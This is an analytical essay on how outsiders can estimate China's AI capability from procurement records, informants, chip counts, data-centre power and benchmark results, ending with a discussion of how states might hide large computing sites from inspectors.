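Procurement requests reveal much more specific interests than a data center could. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* mentions drone swarms, deepfake tools, ship tracking, cyber defense and ways to find targets on land, at sea and in space. A request can also point to a weakness, because an army has less reason to ask for something it already has. But some requests will produce nothing, and a detailed specification doesn't mean anyone can meet it.

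Award notices show which organizations won contracts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used what CSET describes as a new dataset of 2,857 AI-related award notices to study how the PLA uses civilian AI. Army Recognition reports in *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* that 1,560 organizations won at least one award and 338 won more than one. Those 338 are the obvious ones for an analyst to follow. If each notice had a single winner, they took about 1,635 of the awards, or nearly five each.

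Many of the suppliers are not traditional defense companies. Firms outside the state-owned industry and the research institutes won 764 contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public contracts for AI-related military systems in the two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The contracts included work on tracking fast-moving targets and quickly generating designs for underwater drones. An analyst who read only the university's research papers would learn about similar techniques but might not know that the army was paying for them.

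Tenders can also contain information about chips. CSET found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and was using language models trained on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used procurement documents to argue for tighter controls shortly before a congressional committee discussed them in April 2026. The documents support the claim that the PLA wants these chips, but they don't show how many it has.

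Comparing totals from different years can mislead. CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* cites an earlier study of nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, while the newer dataset averages over 1,400 notices a year. Military interest in AI very likely grew, but part of the fourfold difference may arise because the earlier study counted only equipment contracts and the newer dataset covers a broader category. Companies and officers have also become more eager to describe ordinary software as AI.

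Secret purchases are a bigger gap. The most sensitive projects presumably never appear in open tenders, and the PLA can stop publishing the rest or block foreign readers at any time. The two recent CSET studies cover requests and awards only through December 2024, which is a long time ago in AI. Even with the tenders, NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* says outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has put AI into use, because they lack systematic and reliable information.

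Analysts should be especially careful about drawing conclusions from what they don't find. The army may have a very large model even if it never publishes a tender for training one, because it can download a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba has released for free. CSET sensibly recommends monitoring open sources continuously to detect changes in priorities and early signs of deployment. A new group of requests for spare parts, training courses or repairs for an AI system would be better evidence that soldiers were using it than another request for a prototype.

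### Informants

A large AI project needs engineers, electricians, suppliers, guards and office staff, and any of them could tell a foreign government about it. If n people each have a chance p of doing so in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance, this comes to 30% for 356 people, the number of DeepSeek's authors, and over 99% for 5,000 people, including construction workers.

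The real chance of learning something important is lower, because a government can vet the people with the most access and tell each of them only what they need to know. Most of the 5,000 would know that a building existed, and some would know how much power it used, but very few would know what model was training inside. The people who could answer the most important questions are also the ones the security service watches most closely.

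In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider three ways to get information from a project's staff: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence activities, which include spying. They think all three are relatively practical, but that it is unclear how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie without getting caught. Scher and Thiergart are more confident that whistleblower programs and interviews would work.

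The setting may partly explain the difference. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an international agreement, under which a country could promise to protect staff who reported violations. Without an agreement, an engineer who contacts a foreign government risks prosecution for espionage, and that government can't simply ask to interview staff. Baker and colleagues say intelligence work may be possible unilaterally, but their doubts about its effectiveness seem well founded when there is no agreement.

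China's travel limits make recruitment harder still. An engineer who needs permission to attend a conference abroad has fewer opportunities to meet a foreign official safely. If the engineer's spouse and children also need permission, defecting may mean leaving them behind. The restrictions could conceivably make a few people resentful enough to talk, but those people would have more trouble leaving the country to do it.

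An informant's report is difficult to check. The informant may want money or asylum, may be repeating office gossip, or may be working for the rival's security service. A second source would help, but if only a dozen people know a fact, asking about it could expose the first source. During the Second World War, the Allies had many secret reports on German tank factories and still overestimated production several times over. Baker and colleagues note that other countries also find intelligence hard to verify, which is a problem for a government that needs allies to act on a report but can't tell them where it came from.

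Well-chosen physical details can help an analyst test whether an informant has access to a site. An informant who correctly describes the cooling towers may have worked there, or may have seen them in a commercial satellite image. Saying that the whole site will shut down next Tuesday is a riskier claim, which a thermal image might confirm. A correct prediction would be good evidence of access, unless the security service had supplied the date to make the informant look reliable. It would still be weak evidence for the informant's claims about the model's capabilities.

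## From computing capacity to AI capability

An observer who knew exactly how many AI chips a rival had could calculate the rival's largest possible training run, but would know fairly little about how good the resulting model was. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has matched the test scores of an American model that took roughly 86 times as much computing to train. Tests of released models are much better evidence of capability, though they can't cover a model its developer keeps secret.

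### A training run at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test case because outsiders have already estimated its computing capacity from cooling equipment and chip sales. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of the three working buildings at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose that one developer used all of them for 90 days, and that the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed, a share known as utilization:

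1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.3 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

Huawei reported 30% utilization for a training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the same figure for larger clusters.

A better estimate for Horinger is probably half that total, or about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, which have no built-in support for FP8, the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek uses in training, so a developer there would probably have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed. The third building showed no sign of operating until August 2026, so a 90-day run on all three buildings could hardly have finished before November.

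The table compares this 16-bit run with Epoch AI's estimates for known models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI | Runs of this size at Horinger in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 0.4 |
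| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 32 |

Horinger could support one of the largest training runs in the world, judging by its computing capacity alone. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in July 2026.

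The scores follow the computing very loosely, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as much computing as GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher. An analyst who knew only how much computing each model's training took would have ranked Grok 4 far above everything else in the table, but it scored slightly below GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

Estimates of the computing used in training are rough even for American models. Epoch AI labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. It gives no training figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If outsiders don't know how much computing went into models that anyone can pay to use, they are unlikely to estimate it more accurately for a secret Chinese one.

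### How quickly the range widens

The Horinger calculation uses one value for each input, and any of those values could be wrong. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 16-bit result of 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Input | Range | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 to 238 MW | 1.3 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip type | all Ascend 910B to all Nvidia B200 | 1.6 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
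| Utilization | 12% to 40% | 0.7 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of the site used for one run | 10% to 100% | 0.2 to 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| All four together | | 0.05 to 7.3 × 10²⁶ |

The power range uses Epoch's usual margin, a factor of 1.4 either way. For chip type, I need only the operations each chip performs per watt, which can be calculated from the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list. An analyst could not rule out Nvidia's B200 at a site with an unknown owner, though nobody would expect to find it on Huawei's own campus. The low figure for utilization is 12%, which allows for breakdowns and restarts. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time, so I multiplied 30% by 40%.

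The combined range runs from a campus that could train a model with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 to one that could use almost 50% more than Grok 4. The top is about 156 times the bottom, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined range covers a factor of about 17.

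Most of that uncertainty comes from the share of the site used for one run. If the analyst knew that share, the factor would fall from 17 to about 5. Better satellite images would not help much in estimating it. If the buildings aren't linked well enough to work on one model, a run could use only about half of the campus's computing capacity, because the largest working building holds no more than that.

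The 90-day training time is also a choice. Epoch AI found that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A government could double the total computation by training for another 90 days, but the finished model would be based on older methods.

### Better methods with the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a common scale using their scores on 38 tests, then assumed that:

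capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

The constant k is the amount of capability that extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation came in several sizes trained in the same way, so differences in capability within it should come from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency gain of:

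e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing a year later, but the range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold gain. The main source of uncertainty is k. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of fourfold or fivefold, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. For the models with the best methods at any given time, rather than those with the highest capability, their central estimate is a ninefold annual gain, with a range of threefold to 40-fold.

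Suppose two developers each do a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but one uses methods a year more advanced. To match that developer's result, the other would need 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations if methods become three times as efficient each year, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ if they become six times as efficient.

In the same equation, capability rises with the logarithm of computing, so outside observers can make a large error in estimating computing and a smaller one in estimating capability. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, while a tenfold increase in computing adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. That is roughly eight months of progress, or six to ten months depending on which Llama generation the estimate uses. The 17-fold range for Horinger then amounts to about ten months of progress if the rival's methods are known. These figures rest on a few weak assumptions,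 chiefly that a relationship estimated from Llama holds for much larger runs and for Chinese developers.

Average progress in methods can't explain Kimi K2.5's 86-fold saving in computing over Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later, long enough for a threefold saving if methods improve sixfold a year, or about ninefold if they improve 50-fold. Perhaps xAI used its computing inefficiently, Moonshot learned from the outputs of stronger models, or the tests miss things that Grok 4 does better. The average rate is a poor guide to the difference between any particular pair of developers.

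### Experiments, inference and copying

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is a better model than GPT-4.5 but probably took less computing to train. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text (pre-training), then refine it (post-training). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that, until recently, pre-training usually took about 100 times as much computing as post-training. In late 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made extra post-training far more useful. By Epoch's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training computing by a factor of ten and still get the same performance.

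In Epoch's example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for $22 million. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5, partly because it faced pressure from competitors and lacked time to apply them at full scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

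Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone watching its data centers would have seen rapid growth and could easily have concluded that the next model's training run was much larger than the previous model's.

Much of the computing went to experiments. Developers test new designs and training data on small models before they commit to a large run, and many of those tests yield no improvement. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or inference. The pattern seems to hold in China too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final runs account for a minority of spending on research computing, with new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax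 and Z.ai. Cunningham thinks a final run may take a fifth or less of a program's total.

How the developer divides the year's computing makes a large difference at Horinger. In a full year at 30% utilization, the three buildings could do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If half of that went to inference, and a fifth of the rest to one final training run, the run would get about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-5's. If the whole year's computing went to a single run, that run would be about 1.5 times as large as Grok 4's.

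In an emergency, a government could take the chips that serve customers and use them for training. It would have more trouble skipping experiments, because developers need them to find better methods. A country with more computing can run more experiments, so an advantage in chips may gradually become an advantage in methods.

A developer can also save computing through distillation, which means training its own model on answers collected from a stronger one. Those answers are produced in someone else's data center and take relatively little computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to generate each token, so a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

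Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the training computation for such a model doesn't include everything that contributed to it. For the same reason, a count of a rival's chips could lead analysts to badly underestimate the capability of a model that learned from American models. Copying helps a developer catch up much more than it helps one build something better than every model available to copy.

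### DeepSeek's chips and its models

DeepSeek publishes more about its training than most developers, but outsiders still disagree about its resources. The chip time it disclosed for V3's final training run equals about 320 chips running for a year. Some experts think DeepSeek spent half a billion dollars on computing, which would rent about 28,500 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour.

According to Cunningham, a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting has DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly saying that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, which would make the 16,000 chips worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The value of the chips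 therefore depends on the task, even when the count is accurate.

It isn't clear what DeepSeek has trained on Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Huawei did not specify which part. Post-training consists largely of having the model write answers and scoring them, which suits Huawei's chips much better than pre-training does.

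In June, the Shenzhen government made a more specific but more modest claim. It said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That cluster has less than 1% of Horinger's computing capacity. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted at the time that Chinese chipmakers were doing well with inference but struggling with training.

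DeepSeek's Huawei fleet was large enough either to pre-train a model or to run inference and post-training, so its size doesn't show which the company used it for. If all 16,000 chips were from the newer Ascend 950 series, which supports FP8, they could do about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 30% utilization, enough to train V3.2 almost nine times. Cunningham calculates that the fleet could also plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. Nothing public shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on it.

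Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made the stronger claim that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham infers from Meituan's complaints about limited memory that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, and estimates that the run lasted about 33 days. Outsiders cannot verify the account, but its figures are consistent with one another. The case also illustrates how little an observer can infer about a model's capability from the size of the cluster, because LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

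DeepSeek may soon attempt something similar. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report, based on unnamed industry sources, that the company would train its next model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly aims to train the model on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

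Published code makes the plan more believable. On September 30, DeepSeek released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend 950, including software that moves data between chips during training. The tools show that DeepSeek is preparing to train on these chips, but not that a large run would succeed. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek can't buy the computing it needs and will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

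### The planned site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek's planned data center at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, shows how a chip count could mislead. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode, relaying Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. These details come from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the site belongs to it.

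The 160,000 chips, at about half an H100e each, would provide around 81,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. Because they support FP8, they could do the full 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An observer who assumed that DeepSeek would use them for training might therefore predict a training run 88 times as large as V3.2's, when the company was planning to use them to answer more questions from users.

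The reports about V5 and Ulanqab are compatible because DeepSeek could train V5 somewhere else before the new site opens. Plans can also change. The chips would be just as capable of training models regardless of what their owner first intended, and the change would not be visible from outside the building.

The order may also shrink or arrive late. It equals half the 950DTs that Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026, and that forecast looks optimistic given China's memory shortage. If the chips draw as much power as those planned for Horinger's next building, they would use about 280 MW, leaving most of a one-gigawatt site's power for other equipment.

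### Tests of released models

Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's released models, so analysts don't have to infer their capability from chips. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own results to check its setup.

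| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Converting software to another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

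V4 Pro did well on familiar public tests and much worse on the puzzles and PortBench, neither of which is public. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth. It chose its tests before it knew the results, and a developer can't easily tune a model to questions it has never seen. But CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the work. They can rerun the public tests, but not PortBench, which CAISI built itself.

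Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. From January to May 2026, it found that open models were four months behind on average. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this lag is often a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries, though it doesn't measure that gap directly.

The estimates of four and eight months are closer than they appear. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. In April 2026, its highest score for a Chinese model was 152, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, close to GPT-5's 150. Both organizations therefore found that the best Chinese models that spring were about as good as GPT-5, and much of their disagreement seems to come from how they convert scores into months.

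The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading one was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch also found that, for about $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. An estimate of Z.ai's computing capacity would not have revealed this ability.

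### Models that nobody outside can test

A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may have a better one it hasn't released. CAISI compared only publicly released models. Epoch's table includes one system labeled "unreleased", a mathematics assistant from Google DeepMind, but has no score for it.

Comparing two countries is harder still, because both may be holding something back:

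true lag = lag between released models + American private lead − Chinese private lead

A country's private lead is how far its best unreleased model is ahead of its best released one. Suppose China's released models are eight months behind America's. If American companies have models six months ahead of what they sell, and Chinese companies have models two months ahead, the true lag is 12 months. If the Americans are two months ahead and the Chinese eight, the true lag is two months. Neither CAISI nor Epoch can tell these cases apart.

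Chinese companies often release strong models openly, which suggests that their unreleased models are usually only slightly better. DeepSeek and Moonshot gain customers and attention by publishing their best work quickly. That reasoning applies much less to a military laboratory, which does not compete for business.

Computing capacity could help set an upper limit on the size of a private lead, but only a loose one. By the earlier estimate, an eight-month lead takes about ten times the computing if the methods stay the same. Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, based partly on a guess about how much text it learned from. A secret model trained with ten times as much computing would need 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which the known chips at Horinger could perform in just under four months. Nothing suggests that this is happening there.

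### What computing capacity still limits

Estimates of computing capacity are most useful for ruling out very large projects. A training run of 10²⁸ operations, 20 times the size of Grok 4's, would take the three buildings at Horinger about 13 years in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if their capacity were at the top of Cottier and Bye's interval, utilization reached 40% and the developer somehow trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take almost three years. An observer could therefore safely conclude that nobody had trained such a model at Horinger by the end of 2026, even if nearly all their other estimates were wrong.

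That limit matters more if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to attempt the largest runs, although better methods might let it match their results somewhat later.

National totals also give a rough estimate of the lead that chips alone should provide. The United States has about seven times China's share of the computing capacity added since 2022. If each country used the same fraction for its best model and had equally good methods, the United States would lead by about seven months. This is close to the measured lag, but partly by luck, because neither country allocates its computing capacity that way.

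A rival's chip count limits how widely it can use a finished model more directly than it limits how good the model is. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro. Ten times as many chips, as at Ulanqab, could process 31 to 48 trillion. If an AI agent working all day needed 50 million tokens, those chips could run roughly 600,000 to a million agents. DeepSeek's lighter V4 Flash could process about three and a half times as many tokens on the same chips, so a rival willing to use a weaker model could run two to three million agents.

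## Hiding large computing sites

Outsiders could not confidently rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents in a large country, although they would probably find a site that size if its owner made no effort to hide it. A secret site is also an expensive way to hide AI work. Using a known commercial data center would be quicker and leave far fewer traces.

### Detectability by size

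Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center has to be before it looks like any other building. They begin with sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column of the table, which isn't theirs, shows how much training each site could do in 90 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed.

| Capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Detectability | Training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice GPT-4's |
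| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to distinguish | 4.6 × 10²⁴, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning units | No distinctive exterior | 4.6 × 10²³, about a tenth of DeepSeek-V3.2's |

A site of 10,000 H100e fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less had a cooling tower, so they call a row of towers beside such a small building anomalous.

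That is a useful clue, but small buildings are so common that in a country with 5 million of them, 3% would be 150,000 buildings. Analysts would have to separate the tall towers on the ground beside a data center from the smaller ones on other buildings' roofs. Koopmanschap and Barten think the two look different enough to tell apart.

Sites with 1,000 H100e usually use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-meter container with two to six cooling units, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units.

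Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single study, Clymer's classifier, can show that sites of 10,000 H100e are detectable but can't show that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that public researchers don't know about.

Detection depends mainly on a site's power use, because satellite images show the equipment that removes heat. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100e at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus, and about 23,000 at the ratio it expects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. China's less efficient chips therefore make a given amount of computing harder to hide. As they improve, a site just small enough to escape notice will be able to do more computing, even without better concealment.

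A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's already fits in a site well below the limit. This isn't very worrying in itself, since anyone can download that model, so a government would gain little by secretly training a similar one. A secret project meant to overtake the leading developers would probably need a much larger site.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner actively conceals them, though they expect 100,000 to be difficult to hide. This range is their judgment, and they don't estimate the probability of detection at either end or the cost of concealment. They say the subject needs more research. The top of the range matters most because xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100e. A site of that capacity would have about 150 MW of IT power with H100s, or 210 MW with Horinger's mix of chips.

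### The limit set by untraced chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip sales to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. They start from the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch did not trace to an owner, and expect that further work could trace much of it, leaving "on the order of a million" as an approximate upper bound. The reduction to about a million is a guess, and without it the bound would be 4.5 million.

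The bound is even less useful for China. The traced chips belong to American companies, so tracing them rules out almost nothing about Chinese ones. A separate bound for China has to include its whole stock, which is 1.12 million H100e from official sales and domestic production plus whatever smugglers brought in. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling brings the total to about 1.8 million, and its range gives 1.4 to 2.7 million. These figures stop at the end of 2025, and Chinese chipmakers may have added another 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

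Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where the chip is or how it is being used. If a government secretly used 50,000 of a cloud company's chips, those chips would still count as traced.

In practice, a hidden cluster would be much smaller than these bounds, because most untraced chips are probably in ordinary use. To collect a million H100e at the end of 2025, Beijing would have had to take more than half of China's AI computing capacity from companies, whose customers would have noticed. Housing it all at one site would require about 1,500 MW of IT power with H100s, or 2,100 MW with Horinger's mix. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has 946 MW. Heat and electricity therefore limit a single hidden site much more tightly than chip supply does, and the chip count is more useful as a limit on the total a state could be hiding across all its sites.

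### Secret sites, false purposes and commercial data centers

A state could build a site that nobody knows about, give a known site a false purpose, or do secret work in an ordinary commercial data center.

| Form of concealment | Main cost | Traces that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown site | New building, power supply and staff, and about two years of construction | Cleared land, cooling equipment, electricity use, missing chips, builders |
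| False purpose | The same construction, plus a believable cover | The same physical traces, at a site observers already know |
| Commercial data center | Income from the customers it displaces | Staff, displaced customers, company accounts, workload records |

A secret site of 10,000 H100e with Horinger's mix of chips would cost about $800 million at Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, before any spending on secrecy. The state would also have to get the chips there without leaving a gap in anyone's sales records. Iran hid its centrifuge program for more than 15 years, but a data center would be harder to hide because it gives off more heat for its size. If 10 MW of computers occupy 2,000 square meters, they give off 5,000 watts per square meter, about 30 times as much as a typical centrifuge plant and half as much as one of the old diffusion plants.

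A state that gives a computing site a false purpose can build it in the open, without hiding thousands of construction workers. But the cover story is believable only if the supposed activity would need similar amounts of power and cooling. A site presented as a 100 MW warehouse would look suspicious as soon as the cooling equipment arrived. Observers also know where to look, so they can buy new images every month and check whether the site behaves as its owner claims. Presenting the site as an ordinary data center would be much more believable, but the state might as well use an ordinary data center for the secret work.

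**Commercial data centers.** At $2 per H100e an hour, using 10,000 H100e for 90 days would cost about $43 million in lost rent. This is cheaper than building a new site if a project needs the chips for only a few months. Over five years, the lost rent would come to almost $900 million, slightly more than the cost of the new site, so this option isn't necessarily cheaper in the long run. The project can start immediately, and the building, its cooling and its electricity use don't have to change.

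A commercial site could also host a fairly large project without much disruption. At Horinger, a 90-day training run in 16-bit arithmetic would use about 2.3% of the three working buildings' computing capacity if it were the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and about 11% if it were the size of GPT-4's. No outside estimate of the campus's activity is accurate enough to reveal either run.

Intercepting communications probably wouldn't help much. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips on the site's internal network. External traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and intermittent, and a determined operator could eliminate it. Observers would have to rely mainly on people, including engineers, salespeople who suddenly have less capacity to sell, and customers whose jobs are delayed.

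The strongest reason for a government to avoid a commercial site is that a cloud company has many employees, suppliers and customers whom the security services didn't choose. At its own facility, the government can vet everyone. A state that fears theft of its model more than discovery of its building might decide that a secret site is worth the money.

The Soviet centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk suggest that a state can hide activity at a site its rival already knows about. American analysts had found the site and measured its power supply well, but they misjudged what was happening there.

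Even under a treaty, inspectors would struggle to rule out secret work in a commercial data center. Using the registers of chip activity that Scher and Thiergart discuss, Horinger's operator would have to account for nearly 98% of the campus's computing over 90 days to rule out a run the size of V3.2's. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of verification to be difficult, partly because better methods keep reducing the amount of computing needed for a violation.

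### Underground sites and private power supplies

Putting a data center underground would hide its roof and racks, but the heat would still have to come out. Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 20°C would take more than 4,000 cubic meters of air every second, which requires large openings and many fans. Water absorbs much more heat for its volume, so the site would need only about 2.4 cubic meters a second if the water warmed by 10°C. The site would then have to release the warm water into a river or lake or cool it again at the surface. A thermal camera might detect the outflow, depending on how quickly it mixed with colder water.

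Construction also leaves traces above ground. If floor area grows in proportion to computing capacity, a site of 100,000 H100e needs about 20,000 square meters. With chambers 6 meters high, builders would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, or about 8,000 truckloads of 15 cubic meters each. Satellite images could show the entrances, roads and piles of rock, though a mine, a railway tunnel or a military bunker could leave the same traces.

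Vibrations are another possible clue. Koopmanschap and Barten note that compressors and fans shake the ground, and that seismic sensors can detect this where cameras are useless. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so they can only help confirm a suspicion. The operator may also be able to dampen the vibrations.

A private power supply would keep a site out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this form of concealment "relatively straightforward at any scale", but the power plant itself is much harder to hide. A gas plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 150 MW of waste heat for every 100 MW it supplies. The computers turn that 100 MW into heat too, so the project gives off 250 MW, compared with 100 MW if it used grid power. The plant also needs a steady supply of gas, and its exhaust may be detectable from space, as it was at Southaven.

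Private power plants may become less suspicious as they become more common. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own electricity could make such plants normal. An observer who saw a gas plant next to a large building might then reasonably assume that both belonged to an ordinary cloud company.

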